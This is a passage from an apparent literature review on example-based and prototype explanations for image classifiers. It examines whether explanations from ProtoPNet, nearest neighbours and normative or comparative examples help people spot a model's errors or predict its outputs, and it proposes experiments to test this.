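Chen and colleagues had reason to expect that people would see the similarities. They found that the regions closest to a given prototype usually showed the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses or the yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. But those regions were the best matches from thousands of photographs. A user starts with one photograph and sees the prototypes closest to it, which may not be very close.

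A prototype doesn't have to look like the part of a picture it matches for the model to classify the picture correctly. Davoodi and colleagues explain that the model only has to place the picture nearer to the right class than to the others. If a picture of a fox is at a distance of 5 from the fox prototype and 6 from the wolf prototype, the model outputs "fox", even if neither prototype resembles anything in the picture. The researchers trained a network, TesNet, on seven groups of cats, dogs and their relatives, with one prototype per group. It was right about 88% of the time, although its prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched.

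Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that people can follow ProtoPNet only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when a person sees them as similar. They tested this link in both directions.

Researchers first took correctly classified bird photographs and looked for tiny changes that would make the network match a prototype to an absurd part of the picture. No colour value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for people to notice. In one case, the network had matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head in the photograph. After the change, it matched the same prototype to the bird's stomach with even higher similarity, which shows that a network can assign high similarity to patches that look nothing alike. The classification stayed correct, so someone who checked only the output would not notice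 anything wrong.

The other experiment used JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller and leaves faint traces in the picture. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the photographs of 100 species but not those of the other 100, as might happen if the pictures came from different sources. They trained ProtoPNets on these photographs, then tested them on compressed and uncompressed copies of the same new photographs. Without compression, the similarity scores fell sharply and the networks were less accurate. A person who sees one bird's head matched to another will assume that the network responds to the plumage, so she would expect the same output for both copies of a photograph and would sometimes be wrong.

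Both experiments used deliberate manipulation, and neither involved human participants. Hoffmann and colleagues say that the first result is not very surprising and that prototypes often work well. They consider the compression result more important in practice, because real pictures come from different cameras and hospitals. Training on altered pictures made the networks more robust but less accurate.

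A patch of a photograph and a prototype may look alike, but the model may match them for a different reason than a person would guess. To find the reason, Nauta and colleagues changed one property of the photograph at a time (hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture) and measured how far the model's similarity score for the prototype fell. For example, if a score of 2.4 falls to 0.9 when the hue changes but only to 2.3 when the shape changes, the match depends more on colour than on shape.

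One prototype shows red webbed feet. Hue mattered most in matching it, and the closest photographs from other species showed red feet, though a person might expect webbed ones. Another prototype shows a red eye but closely matches birds with black eyes, because the network responds to the light and dark stripes around the eye. A third, from a spotted catbird, is green but depends on its dotted pattern. Someone who relied on these pictures would make systematic mistakes when predicting how the network responds to altered images. For example, they would expect a change of eye colour to matter when it hardly does, and might overlook a change to the stripes.

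Nauta and colleagues suggest putting these measurements beside each prototype and claim that this makes the model easier to simulate. The claim seems plausible, because a person who reads that "hue matters most" knows what to look for, but they did not test it on people. They argue that users can't say which properties matter to the model. That is a good reason not to ask users for their opinions, but the researchers could still have compared people's predictions with and without the notes.

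Position and angle can also affect the match. When Sinhamahapatra and colleagues cropped a photograph of a western grebe to its head, two of ProtoPNet's three closest prototypes came from other species. ProtoTree took the same path through its decision tree when they cropped or rotated the picture, so the problem doesn't affect every network equally. *PIP-Net* (2023) introduces a later part-prototype network that tries to bring the network's measure of similarity closer to people's. It suggests that the two diverge because earlier networks encourage interpretable prototypes only at the level of whole classes.

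### What later studies asked people to do

In many later studies, people judged the prototypes themselves. Participants in Sinhamahapatra and colleagues' user study did not consider many of the learned prototypes useful. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), participants decided whether a prototype's patches showed one thing or two, sorted the patches into groups if they saw two, and later judged whether the resulting prototypes were more consistent. In Carloni's *Human-Aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a radiologist assessed ProtoPNet's prototypes of breast masses and largely agreed with its explanations. None of these judgements shows whether a person could predict the model's output, although inconsistent prototypes would presumably make that harder.

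*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes a debugging study in which researchers added misleading patches to a ProtoPNet's training photographs and asked people to remove the prototypes that had picked up the patches. Of the model's 1,509 prototypes, 27 clearly focused on the patches. Participants had to recognise prototypes that the model should not use, which may help them anticipate some errors, but they did not have to predict its output.

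*EPIC* (2025) comes closer to a prediction test. Its method adds prototypes to an already trained image classifier. In one study, participants judged whether the model's output was correct, which measures acceptance and error detection. In the other, they saw a photograph with explanations for the two classes that the model had activated most and had to tell them apart. They did better than the 50% expected from guessing. The task resembles the four-way choice in HIVE, but with two options.

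*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to create prototypes for classifiers whose training data is unavailable. In most of the user study, participants rated from 1 to 5 how similar a prototype was to the input and how well a set of prototypes fitted together, and chose which method explained an image best. ProDG had the best average preference rank, 1.85, compared with 1.95 for InfoDisent and 2.20 for EPIC.

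In one task that had right answers, participants saw an image with two explanations, one built from classes the model had strongly activated and one from random classes, and chose the explanation that matched the image better. They were right 73% of the time on ImageNet photographs. Borycki and colleagues conclude that the explanations improve people's understanding of the model's predictions. But a participant who sees a tortoise can choose the prototypes that look like tortoises without knowing anything about the model, and this is easy when the other prototypes come from random classes. Their paper also describes the task inconsistently, in one place presenting the options as sets of prototypes for different classes.

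The reported accuracy is 57% for EPIC and 59% for InfoDisent, but these may not be fair comparisons. ProDG's standard deviation, 0.44, is what individual right-or-wrong answers would produce at ProDG's accuracy. InfoDisent's is 0.15, which looks more like the spread between participants' average scores. The figures may therefore come from studies with different designs.

Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DisParQ*, introduced a method that assigns each location in a photograph to exactly one of up to 16 part concepts, such as a wheel or a dog's nose, chosen from a dictionary of 1,024 learned prototypes. They report that these concepts are more consistent across photographs than those of methods that rely on language, and that a user study confirmed this. Consistent concepts should be easier to recognise, but their consistency doesn't show whether people could use them to predict the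 model's output.

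## When similar examples mislead

People often see no resemblance between a part-prototype network's patches and the regions it matches them to. Nearest neighbours can cause the opposite problem, because they may look so much like the input that people accept a false output. People may also notice a feature that the neighbours share with the input, assume that the model relies on it, and mispredict what the model will do with other inputs. Nearly all of the experiments measure whether people accept false outputs, although only mispredictions lower simulatability.

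### Wrong about the digit or wrong about the model

The handwritten 6 that the network classified as 0 can mislead a person in either way alone. Suppose its upper stroke is very short, its lines are thick, and its three nearest neighbours are thick 0s of much the same shape. Suppose also that the network responds to the short stroke and ignores the thickness. A researcher could test what participants have learned by asking them to predict the outputs for two more 6s. One is thin with a short stroke, and the network classifies it as 0. The other is thick with a long stroke, and the network classifies it as 6.

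| What the participant concludes | Accepts the false 0? | Prediction for the thin 6 with a short stroke | Prediction for the thick 6 with a long stroke | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is a 0, because its shape matches | Yes | 0 | 6 | 100% |
| It is a 0, because its thick lines match | Yes | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| It is a 6, and the short stroke confused the network | No | 0 | 6 | 100% |
| It is a 6, and the thick lines confused the network | No | 6 | 0 | 0% |

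The participant in the top row accepts an error but gets both predictions right. She is wrong about which digit the writer meant, but she now reads the digit much as the network classifies it. The participant in the bottom row spots the error but gets both predictions wrong. So even if neighbours make people accept more errors, they don't necessarily make the model harder to predict.

### The steps of the argument

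Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, argue that neighbours fool people because they often look deceptively similar to the input. If we spell this out and extend it to predictions about the model, the argument has five steps:

1. When the model makes an error, the program shows training cases that the model places close to the input, usually from the wrongly predicted class.
2. Those cases look like the input to a person.
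3. People treat the resemblance as evidence that the output is right.
4. People also assume that the model based its output on whatever they can see the pictures have in common.
5. The model actually relied on something else.

People will accept more of the model's errors if the similar examples look like the input and they trust that resemblance. They will mispredict the model only if they also mistake the resemblance for the reason for the model's output.

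Step 1 describes how the search works, so it needs no experiment. The digit studies test step 3 on the assumption that the neighbours look similar. Experiments with photographs are relevant to step 2, because wrongly predicted classes resemble the input more in some collections than in others. Step 5 is at least sometimes true. For example, the red-eye prototype matched birds because of the stripes around the eye. None of the studies below tests step 4 by asking people what the model will do with a new input.

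### Digits that people can read

Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, ran three user studies in which the classifier's error rate varied from 3% to 60%. Seeing neighbours affected only how people judged the errors, making them seem less wrong. Ford and colleagues found the same pattern in both of their experiments. In one, people rated errors 1.82 with neighbours and 1.62 without. In the other, 184 people rated errors 1.40 on average beside their three nearest neighbours and 1.24 beside three unrelated digits. Ratings of correct outputs did not change reliably.

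The effect is consistent but small. The differences of 0.20 and 0.16 are 5% and 4% of the range of the 1-to-5 scale, and all four averages are well below the midpoint of 3.

The averages also don't show how many people the neighbours misled. A rise of 0.20 could mean that one rating in five moved from 1 to 2, so some people were slightly less sure the network was wrong. It could also mean that one rating in 20 moved from 1 to 5, so a few people accepted the error completely. The unrelated digits may account for part of the gap too. A 6 labelled as 0 might look more wrong beside a 3 and a 7 than it would alone, in which case the neighbours misled people less than the comparison suggests.

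The number of errors affected people's opinions more broadly than the neighbours did. Once more than 4% of the outputs were wrong, people trusted the network less and considered it less correct and less reasonable.

### Digits that people cannot read

These participants had been reading digits since childhood, so three training pictures were unlikely to change their minds. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, repeated the task with digits from Kannada, an Indian script. Each of 96 English speakers rated the model's answers for 21 familiar digits and 21 Kannada ones. Nine of the answers in each set were wrong. Every answer came with three nearest neighbours, and before each set participants saw an average picture of every digit in it.

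On the five-point scale, people gave errors an average rating of 2.15 for familiar digits and 3.15 for Kannada digits, the latter slightly on the "correct" side of neutral. Ford and Keane also counted ratings of 1 or 2 as spotting an error and ratings of 4 or 5 as missing it, apparently leaving out neutral ratings. By this count, people spotted 77% of the errors in familiar digits and 43% in Kannada digits. They did much better on correct outputs, recognising nearly all of them for familiar digits and 90% for Kannada digits.

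People spent about 15.4 seconds on each error in either script, so they did not look longer to make up for not knowing Kannada. They missed far more of the Kannada errors than the familiar ones, but rated the neighbours as slightly more helpful for the Kannada errors (3.71 against 3.49).

Ford and Keane conclude that the neighbours did not help people identify errors in the unfamiliar script. The experiment can't show this, because every participant saw neighbours. The drop from 77% to 43% measures the effect of unfamiliarity. People who can't read Kannada would presumably miss many errors without any examples, and seeing neighbours may have raised, lowered or not changed that number.

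### Everyday objects and dog breeds

Similar examples did not have this harmful effect when people judged photographs of everyday things. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 people judged whether an image classifier's outputs were correct. About half of them judged ImageNet photographs, which range from animals to cooking pots, and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. Everyone saw the classifier's label and confidence score. Some saw nothing else, some also saw one of three kinds of heatmap, and some also saw the three nearest training pictures from the predicted class.

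With ImageNet photographs, people who saw neighbours spotted 63.33% of the classifier's ordinary errors, compared with 60.80% for people who saw only the confidence score. With dogs, people who saw neighbours spotted fewer errors, 33.01% compared with 41.71%. Each percentage is based on roughly 300 to 350 answers, so both differences have a margin of error of about seven points. The ImageNet gain could therefore be due to chance, but the loss on dogs is probably real.

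In both collections, neighbours made people somewhat more likely to recognise a correct output. On dogs, this happened because people accepted more outputs in general (73.4% with neighbours against 66.7% with only the confidence score). On ImageNet, the acceptance rate hardly changed (63.6% against 62.3%), so any improvement there came from people better distinguishing correct outputs from wrong ones.

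The heatmaps did not help people spot ImageNet errors. Among the groups that judged dogs, the one that spotted the most errors (46.18%) saw heatmaps unrelated to the classifier, made by a separate program that marks the most prominent object in a picture. This group also rejected the most outputs overall, which suggests that the poor quality of the maps made people suspicious. A higher score for spotting errors can therefore come from general distrust as well as from understanding.

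The researchers also tested photographs they had altered almost invisibly to make the classifier fail. On altered ImageNet pictures, people were again most accurate with neighbours, scoring about four points higher than with the confidence score alone. On altered dog pictures, both neighbours and heatmaps tended to make people agree with the classifier's errors.

### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation is that people can spot an error only when the neighbours look different from the input. In one of the altered pictures, the classifier labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The nearest training lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks, so comparing them shows that something is wrong. But when the classifier confuses a mountain dog with a Gordon setter, the nearest pictures show a dog almost identical to the one in the photograph.

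As with the dogs, the MNIST collection has many pictures in few classes. It holds 70,000 pictures of only ten digits, so a search among thousands of 0s will probably find some that look like a badly written 6. But participants could read the digits, and most trusted their own reading over the neighbours.

Familiarity and resemblance are hard to separate, because people tend to know less about categories that look alike. For dogs, there is a hint that resemblance matters more than familiarity. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen asked people before each question whether they knew the category, and those who saw neighbours were right 56.35% of the time on breeds they said they knew and 57.75% on breeds they said they didn't. But people may overestimate how well they know a breed, and these figures include the altered pictures.

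The control groups also differed. In the photograph experiment, everyone read a definition of the predicted category before each question and saw three random training pictures that the classifier had confidently and correctly placed in it. The comparison group already knew what a typical member of the category, such as a Gordon setter, looked like, so the experiment measured what closer examples added. Ford and colleagues instead compared neighbours with unrelated digits.

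Whether neighbours help also depends on how often the model is wrong. The experimenters chose equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs, but the classifier is usually right on the full dog collection. When they adjusted the scores to this more realistic mix, people who saw neighbours made the right decision on 82.88% of ordinary dog photographs, more than any other group and slightly more than the classifier working alone with a confidence threshold (81.14%). The neighbours led people to miss errors but still improved their overall accuracy, because most of the outputs they accepted were right.

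### Birds, and neighbours from other classes

Experiments with bird photographs support the account based on resemblance. *HIVE* found that people accepted more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong outputs on birds. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022), people who saw nearest neighbours spotted 33.22% of errors on birds, compared with 41.22% for people who saw no explanation. The two groups judged different classifiers, so some of the gap may be because one classifier's errors were easier to spot. People spotted more errors when boxes marked which parts of the input matched which parts of the neighbours, but explanations that showed more disagreement also led them to reject more correct outputs.

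Nguyen and colleagues varied which neighbours people saw. One group of 33 people saw the five nearest pictures from the predicted species, and another group of 27 saw one picture from each of the five species the classifier rated most probable. Each person judged 30 of the classifier's outputs, drawn from equal pools of correct and wrong ones.

| Photographs | Errors spotted with neighbours from the predicted class | Comparison group | Errors spotted by that group |
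|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.33% | Confidence score only | 60.80% |
| Dogs | 33.01% | Confidence score only | 41.71% |
| Birds (2022) | 33.22% | No explanation | 41.22% |
| Birds (2023) | 22.28% | Neighbours from five species | 49.31% |

Showing people pictures of other probable species more than doubled the share of errors they spotted. A photograph of a tern looks like a Caspian tern when it appears beside five Caspian terns. If an elegant tern is shown too, people can see that the label may be wrong.

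But people who saw several species also accepted fewer of the correct outputs, 79.78% instead of 90.99%. Their overall accuracy still rose from 54.55% to 64.58% because about half of the outputs in the experiment were wrong. The classifier is right on 88.59% of the full test set. At that rate, if people behaved as they did in the experiment, those who saw only the predicted species would judge about 83% of outputs correctly, and those who saw several species about 76%. Showing several species would improve overall accuracy only if the model were right less than about 71% of the time, although it may still be worthwhile where a missed error could do serious harm.

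This experiment does not isolate the effect of resemblance either. The group that saw five species had one picture from the predicted class instead of five, and also learned which other species the classifier rated as likely. Either difference could have made people more cautious.

### Examples that expose an error

*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, by Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, tested explanations for a classifier that identifies mushrooms, a task where mistakes could be fatal. The study compared three kinds of explanation with 501 participants: neighbours, heatmaps, and concepts that describe what parts of the network respond to. Neighbours generally improved people's decisions the most, though the effects varied from one mushroom to another. Explanations of all kinds seemed to work best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong output or to trust a correct one.

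That variation fits the results for lorikeets and setters, and it suggests that an average over many items can hide cases where neighbours mislead people. If neighbours help people catch four errors they would have missed, but lead them to miss four others they would have caught, the average effect is zero even though eight decisions have changed.

Examples can also reveal a weakness in the model even when they look just like the input. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that examples helped people decide when to rely on a model better than lists of important features did. The warning was especially strong when the model had got both of the displayed examples wrong. Someone who sees those errors has reason to distrust the model on similar inputs. People miss this warning if the program shows only the examples' true labels, or picks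 only training cases that the model classified correctly.

### Replacing close neighbours with typical ones

Ford and Keane proposed Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection in 2025 to help people who don't know the subject spot errors. The method shows typical members of the predicted class instead of the ones closest to the input. For Kannada digits, it works as follows:

1. For up to 1,000 training pictures of each digit, LIME finds the regions that matter most to the network's output.
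2. The program keeps the regions that recur across many pictures. It then discards those that contribute little to the network's confidence, using SAGE, a method that estimates the importance of features across a whole dataset.
3. It groups the remaining regions by shape and removes near-duplicates, leaving up to seven for each digit. Each one becomes a mask, which keeps the pixels in that region and sets the rest to zero.
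4. It makes a prototype of each digit by taking the median brightness of every pixel across the training pictures.
5. It compares the training pictures of the predicted digit with this prototype and shows the three that differ least from it within the masks.

The last comparison uses the formula

loss = ρ × Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖².

Here N is a training picture, P is the prototype, Mᵢ is one of the masks and ρ is a constant, which Ford and Keane set to 1. ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prototype has three pixels with brightness (1, 1, 0) and a single mask keeps only the two bright ones. A training picture of (1, 0.9, 0.8) has a loss of 0.01, and one of (0.6, 1, 0) has a loss of 0.16. The method ranks the first picture higher because its loss is lower, although it is further from the prototype when all three pixels count.

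This formula depends on the input only through the class that the network assigned to it, so a program that follows the formula exactly will show the same three pictures, in effect prototypes, for every input with the same output. In a sample of 100 digits, these pictures were further from the input than ordinary neighbours were (an average distance of 6.87 against 4.92) and closer to the prototype (4.14 against 5.55).

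In the user study, half of the 36 outputs were wrong. People who saw these typical pictures gave errors an average rating of 2.49, compared with 2.83 for people who saw ordinary neighbours. Ratings of correct outputs were almost identical, at 4.33 and 4.35. This is better than the result for several bird species, because people became more critical of errors but not of correct outputs. Typical pictures also reduced the share of outright misjudgements from 21% to 17%.

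People were also faster, taking 12.93 seconds per digit instead of 15.68, so they did not gain accuracy by working more slowly. The method may explain some of the speedup. The test used only six Kannada digits, and if the same three pictures appeared with every output of a given digit, participants would have seen them several times and no longer needed to study them.

The experiment had no group without examples, so people might have done equally well with no pictures at all. Ordinary neighbours made errors look more plausible with familiar digits, and typical pictures might just do less harm than those neighbours, rather than help. The method also needs a meaningful average picture of each class. This is easy to compute for centred digits, but the pixel-by-pixel median of a thousand dog photographs would be a blur. *Effects of Error & Expertise on Example-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence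 (XAI)* (2024), a doctoral thesis from University College Dublin, proposes a related remedy, the Altered Neighbours Method, which adapts the examples to cope with errors and users' lack of expertise.

Typical pictures may also make the model harder to predict. If a network reads a 6 with a short upper stroke as a 0, showing the 6 beside three textbook 0s makes the error easy to see but gives no clue to its cause. Showing three oddly shaped 0s that resemble the 6 makes the error harder to spot, but may help a person guess which other 6s the network will misread. Ford and Keane did not ask participants to predict outputs, so their study does not show whether this trade-off occurs in practice.

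### Testing resemblance directly

The evidence that superficial similarity misleads people is indirect, because no experiment described here varies only how similar the examples look. Typical Kannada digits look less like the input than ordinary neighbours do, but they are also clearer specimens of their class. Dogs look more alike than everyday objects do, but they are also less familiar to most people. This evidence is also about accepting errors rather than predicting outputs. The closest evidence on prediction comes from Bayesian Teaching, where people were worse at predicting a model's correct outputs when the method rated the examples as unhelpful. However, that rating measures how a simulated learner would respond, not how alike the pictures look.

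A direct test could start from a single error, such as the 6 classified as 0, and find two sets of training 0s that are equally close to it in latent space, one that looks like the 6 and one that doesn't. A separate group of people would rate how similar the pictures look. Each participant in the main experiment would then see one of the sets. Some would judge whether the output is right, and others would predict the outputs for new digits, some of which share the visible feature with the 6 and some of which share the feature that the network uses. If superficial similarity misleads people about the model, those who saw the lookalikes should predict these outputs less accurately.

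The same design would work for text, where it is easier to control what two examples have in common. The earlier studies of propaganda and film reviews compared a model's own examples with random ones, which differ from the input in wording, subject and latent distance all at once. A researcher could instead pick two reviews that are equally close to the input in the model's latent space, one that repeats a phrase from the input and one that shares no distinctive words with it. People who saw the repeated phrase might expect the output to change if the phrase were removed from the input. The researcher could then measure how often they expect a change that doesn't occur.

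## Normative and comparative examples

When an image classifier makes an error, the image's nearest neighbours usually come from the wrong class. A program could instead show examples of what the user meant, but this is seldom known. It is known in QuickDraw, an online drawing game, because players draw from a prompt. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) used the game in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* to compare normative examples, which come from the intended class, with comparative examples, which come from similar classes. Their 1,150 participants gave their impressions of the system but did not have to predict its outputs.

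### An avocado that the network did not recognise

A QuickDraw player sketches a common object, and a neural network tries to guess what it is. Suppose a player draws an avocado and the network fails to recognise it. As Singh, Imtiaz and Blagojevic (2023) explain in *Towards an Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Sketched Diagram Recognition*, the normative examples came from the true class and the comparative ones from the classes the network rated closest. The player would therefore see one of two displays:

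- **Normative:** other people's avocados. A caption in Microsoft's *Image recognition* describes these as drawings that taught the system what an avocado looks like.
- **Comparative:** drawings that resemble hers but show something else, such as pears or potatoes.

When the network failed to recognise a drawing, participants who saw normative examples rated both their understanding of the system and its capability higher. Comparative examples did not always improve these ratings. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) report in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* that neither kind of example had an effect when the network recognised the drawing.

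Oddly, people thought more highly of a network that had just failed, perhaps because a row of good avocados made the failure look like the player's fault. A player who blames herself may expect the network to recognise her next avocado, and she will mispredict the output if it makes the same mistake again. But she may also have learned from the examples what kind of avocado the network recognises, which would help her predict its output. We can't tell from the ratings whether the examples would make her predictions better or worse.

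### From a conjecture to a finding

Cai and colleagues suggest that comparative examples improved people's opinion of the network less than normative examples did because they sometimes exposed its limitations and surprised people. A player who finds that the network treats her avocado as similar to a potato has learned about one of those limitations. She could think less of the network but become better at predicting what it will do.

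They offer this only as a possibility. Delaney and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the problem may have been the variety in the comparative display, which could include drawings from up to three other classes. A player looking at pears, potatoes and, say, light bulbs has to work out what each has in common with her drawing of an avocado.

Later papers present the conjecture as a result. Jin and colleagues drop the word "possibly" and write that comparative examples did not always improve people's perceptions because they exposed the AI's limitations. *Comparables XAI* (2026) lists as a finding that comparative examples reveal limitations more effectively than normative ones. Microsoft cites the study as one of two references for its advice to show similar examples. The study did not test the advice's claim about prediction and so does not support it, but it may support other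 parts of the advice.

### Lower ratings for counterexamples

Counterexamples also lowered people's ratings in *Cases are King*, a study of case-based reasoning by Gates, Leake and Wilkerson. Their program used the most similar of 85 past cases to predict whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. For example, it might compare a drinker with someone of the same build who had drunk the same amount over the same time.

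Each of 89 participants judged 12 predictions. They saw the most similar case in one of four ways: alone, with a table of similarities and differences, with the same comparison in words, or beside a counterexample, which was the most similar drinker on the other side of the limit. Gates and colleagues expected the counterexample to help people see how far the first case applied.

Participants rated the counterexample display lowest for giving good information, being convincing and inspiring trust. The largest gap, between the counterexample and the table, was about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. In each group, 54% to 58% rated the table higher for good information, and 23% or 24% rated the counterexample higher.

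About half of the program's predictions were wrong, although participants did not know which. A good explanation should make wrong predictions less convincing, but the published comparison averages the ratings for right and wrong predictions, so it does not show whether counterexamples made people doubt only the wrong predictions or all of them. Gates and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Doyle and colleagues, in which counterexamples had little effect overall but were useful when people considered a recommendation incorrect.

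In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, people also gave lower ratings to a related kind of explanation, counterfactuals, which describe how an input would have to differ to get another output. Participants reported understanding these less well than lists of important features, but 11 participants described example-based explanations as easy to understand and a quick way to compare applications. Contrasts seem to be less popular than plain examples, but this doesn't show that they are worse for prediction.

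### The centre of a class and its border

In principle, normative examples show the centre of a class, and comparative examples show what lies across its boundary. If we reduce the latent space to a single line, we can see how much a participant can learn from each.

Suppose drawings fall on a scale where a typical avocado is at 0 and a typical pear is at 10 (the numbers are invented). The network classifies drawings below 4 as avocados and those above 4 as pears. A participant draws an avocado that falls at 5, so the network classifies it as a pear. If she assumes that the network classifies typical avocados correctly, she can already infer that the border is between 0 and 5. The table shows how different displays narrow this range, provided that the network classifies the training drawings correctly and she can judge their positions.

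| Display | Training drawings shown | Where the border could be |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | None | 0 to 5 |
| Normative | Avocados at 0 and 1 | 1 to 5 |
| Comparative | Pears at 4.3 and 5.6 | 0 to 4.3 |
| Normative and comparative | All four | 1 to 4.3 |
| Close pair | An avocado at 3.8 and a pear at 4.3 | 3.8 to 4.3 |

If an edit moves her drawing from 5 to 4.5, the network will still output "pear". She can be certain of this from the comparative display but not from the normative one. If the edit moves the drawing to 3.5, the output becomes "avocado", and only the close pair lets her predict that with certainty. The normative display lets her be certain only about drawings between 0 and 1, which look so much like typical avocados that she would probably have predicted the output correctly without it.

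The pair of examples close to the border does best, and one of the two comes from the intended class. This conflicts with the reasoning above, which implies that comparative examples should help people predict errors near the border and normative ones should add little. An avocado that the network barely recognises shows more clearly where the border is than a typical avocado does. Researchers who compare a typical avocado with a pear that resembles the input are changing both the class of the example and its distance from the border.

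Real latent spaces have many dimensions, so a participant who sees an avocado and a pear side by side still has to work out which difference matters. Normative examples are harder to use when a class is varied. Some people draw an avocado whole and others draw it cut in half with the stone showing, so the average of the two may not look like an avocado. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work on medical images that found normative examples confusing for this reason.

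People may also think about a model's errors in terms of a typical example of the correct class, rather than the border between classes. Delaney and colleagues gave 42 people misclassified digits, such as a 5 that a network had labelled as a 3, and asked them to edit each picture so that the network would label it correctly. People made larger changes than necessary, which brought the picture closer to a prototype of the correct digit.

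Someone who thinks this way may not expect a small edit to change the output, and normative examples could reinforce that belief. However, participants had to correct the picture rather than predict the smallest edit that would work, so a large edit was also a sensible way to make sure that the network got the digit right.

### Contrasts in tests of prediction

Several studies have tested whether contrasts help people predict what a system will do, with mixed results. *Features of Explainability* (2022) compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones in a simulated app that judges whether someone is fit to drive after drinking. According to Delaney and colleagues, participants saw the app's decisions and then predicted its decisions for new cases. Counterfactual explanations helped more than causal ones or no explanation. But the counterfactual explanations described changes to features,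 such as how much someone had drunk, and did not show training cases.

Delaney and colleagues also describe an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues with a simulated app that advises people with diabetes on insulin. Participants given counterfactual or example-based explanations were no better at predicting test cases than those given no explanation. Participants also followed the app's advice when it was wrong.

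Contrasts may be easier to use when they are given as rules than as examples. *Features of Explainability* cites a study in which contrastive rules helped people identify the feature that determined an output, more than contrastive examples did. This may be because people who see two cases have to find the decisive difference themselves, while a rule such as "more than four drinks" states it.

### An experiment that could decide between them

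None of these tests compares training examples from the intended class with similar ones from another class. QuickDraw would be a good place to do so, because the game records what people meant to draw. An experiment could work as follows:

1. Divide participants into four groups, who see unrelated drawings, typical avocados, similar pears, or a close pair with one of each. Every group sees two training drawings beside each input.
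2. Show each participant 20 drawings with the intended object and the network's output. Label the training drawings with the network's outputs too, since their true labels may differ.
3. Show an edited version of each drawing and ask which of two labels the network will output. Half of the edits should change the output, and the edits should range from small to large.
4. Ask participants to predict the outputs for new drawings without any examples in view.
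5. Ask how well they think they understand the network.

Each input has only one contrasting class, so a poor result for the pears could not be due to too many categories. The group with unrelated drawings shows how well people predict without relevant examples, and the close pair shows whether closeness to the border matters.

The new drawings in step 4 must appear without examples because both kinds of example give clues to the network's output. Comparative examples come from the classes that the network rates highest, so a player who sees pears beside a misclassified drawing of an avocado can guess that the output was "pear". Normative examples show the intended class, which matches the output only when the network is right. If the examples stayed on screen, comparative ones could raise scores on errors, and normative ones on correct outputs, without players learning how the network works.

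If the reasoning about borders is correct, people who see pears should predict the effects of small edits better than people who see typical avocados, and those who see the close pair should do best. The groups should differ less on large edits. If people instead judge everything by its resemblance to a typical avocado, those who see normative examples should predict too often that a small edit won't change the output.

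The experiment would need fewer people than the QuickDraw study. By a rough calculation, detecting a difference between 60% and 70% accuracy takes about 350 answers per group, or 18 people with 20 edits each. Answers from the same person tend to be alike, so two or three times as many people would be safer. The ratings in step 5 would show whether people prefer normative examples even when comparative ones help them more. This is plausible, since Hase and Bansal did not find that ratings predicted accuracy.

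### Arranging examples from several classes

A display does not have to choose between the centre and the border. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, combined them in an experiment with a classifier that identifies plant species from their leaves. (The lead author is Fumeng Yang, not the Yang of the Bayesian Teaching experiment.)

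Their program links every leaf to its nearest neighbours, typically eight, in the classifier's internal representation. It then finds the shortest chain of links from the input to each training leaf and ends the chain at the first leaf from another species. It discards chains that never reach another species. If the classifier labels a leaf as primrose, one chain might pass through two increasingly unusual primroses and end at an oak leaf. The last primrose and the oak form a pair across the border, much like the close pair of drawings, and the leaves before them show the steps from the input to that pair.

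The chain starts in the class that the classifier predicted. Yang, Huang and colleagues call the leaves from that class normative, even when the classifier is wrong and the leaves come from a different species than the true one. In QuickDraw, normative examples always came from the object the player meant to draw, so the word means different things in the two studies when the model is wrong.

The researchers arranged the same leaves in three ways. A grid gave each species its own column, a tree put the input at the top with the chains leading down from it, and a graph showed further links among the neighbours. Each leaf appeared as either a grey photograph or a circular chart of its 14 measured features, such as elongation.

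The 33 participants decided whether to follow the recommendations of a classifier that was right 71% of the time. With explanations, they made much better decisions than either people or the classifier alone. The choice between photographs and charts strongly affected their trust, and the layout had a moderate effect. Explanations that were hard to understand could lead people to trust the classifier when they shouldn't, or to distrust it when it was right.

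These results concern acceptance and error detection. The tree might be the best layout for predicting the effects of an edit, because people can follow a chain to the point where the species changes, but participants did not have to make such predictions. All participants saw examples from both sides of the border, so the experiment does not show which side's examples helped.

Suresh and colleagues instead summarise many neighbours. Their classifier sorts single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, into one normal and three abnormal categories. The display shows how the nearest training heartbeats are distributed among the four categories, and physicians can inspect each heartbeat and lay it over others. If 30 of 50 neighbours were normal and 20 belonged to one abnormal category, a physician would see that the input lay near the border between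 the two. A display of only three neighbours, all normal, would not show this.

Fourteen physicians used this display and a list of important features while thinking aloud. When using the feature list, they often found reasons to accept wrong outputs, sometimes abandoning a correct first assessment to look for evidence that supported the classifier. The neighbours let them compare heartbeats from different categories and connect the classifier's uncertainty to medical conditions they knew.

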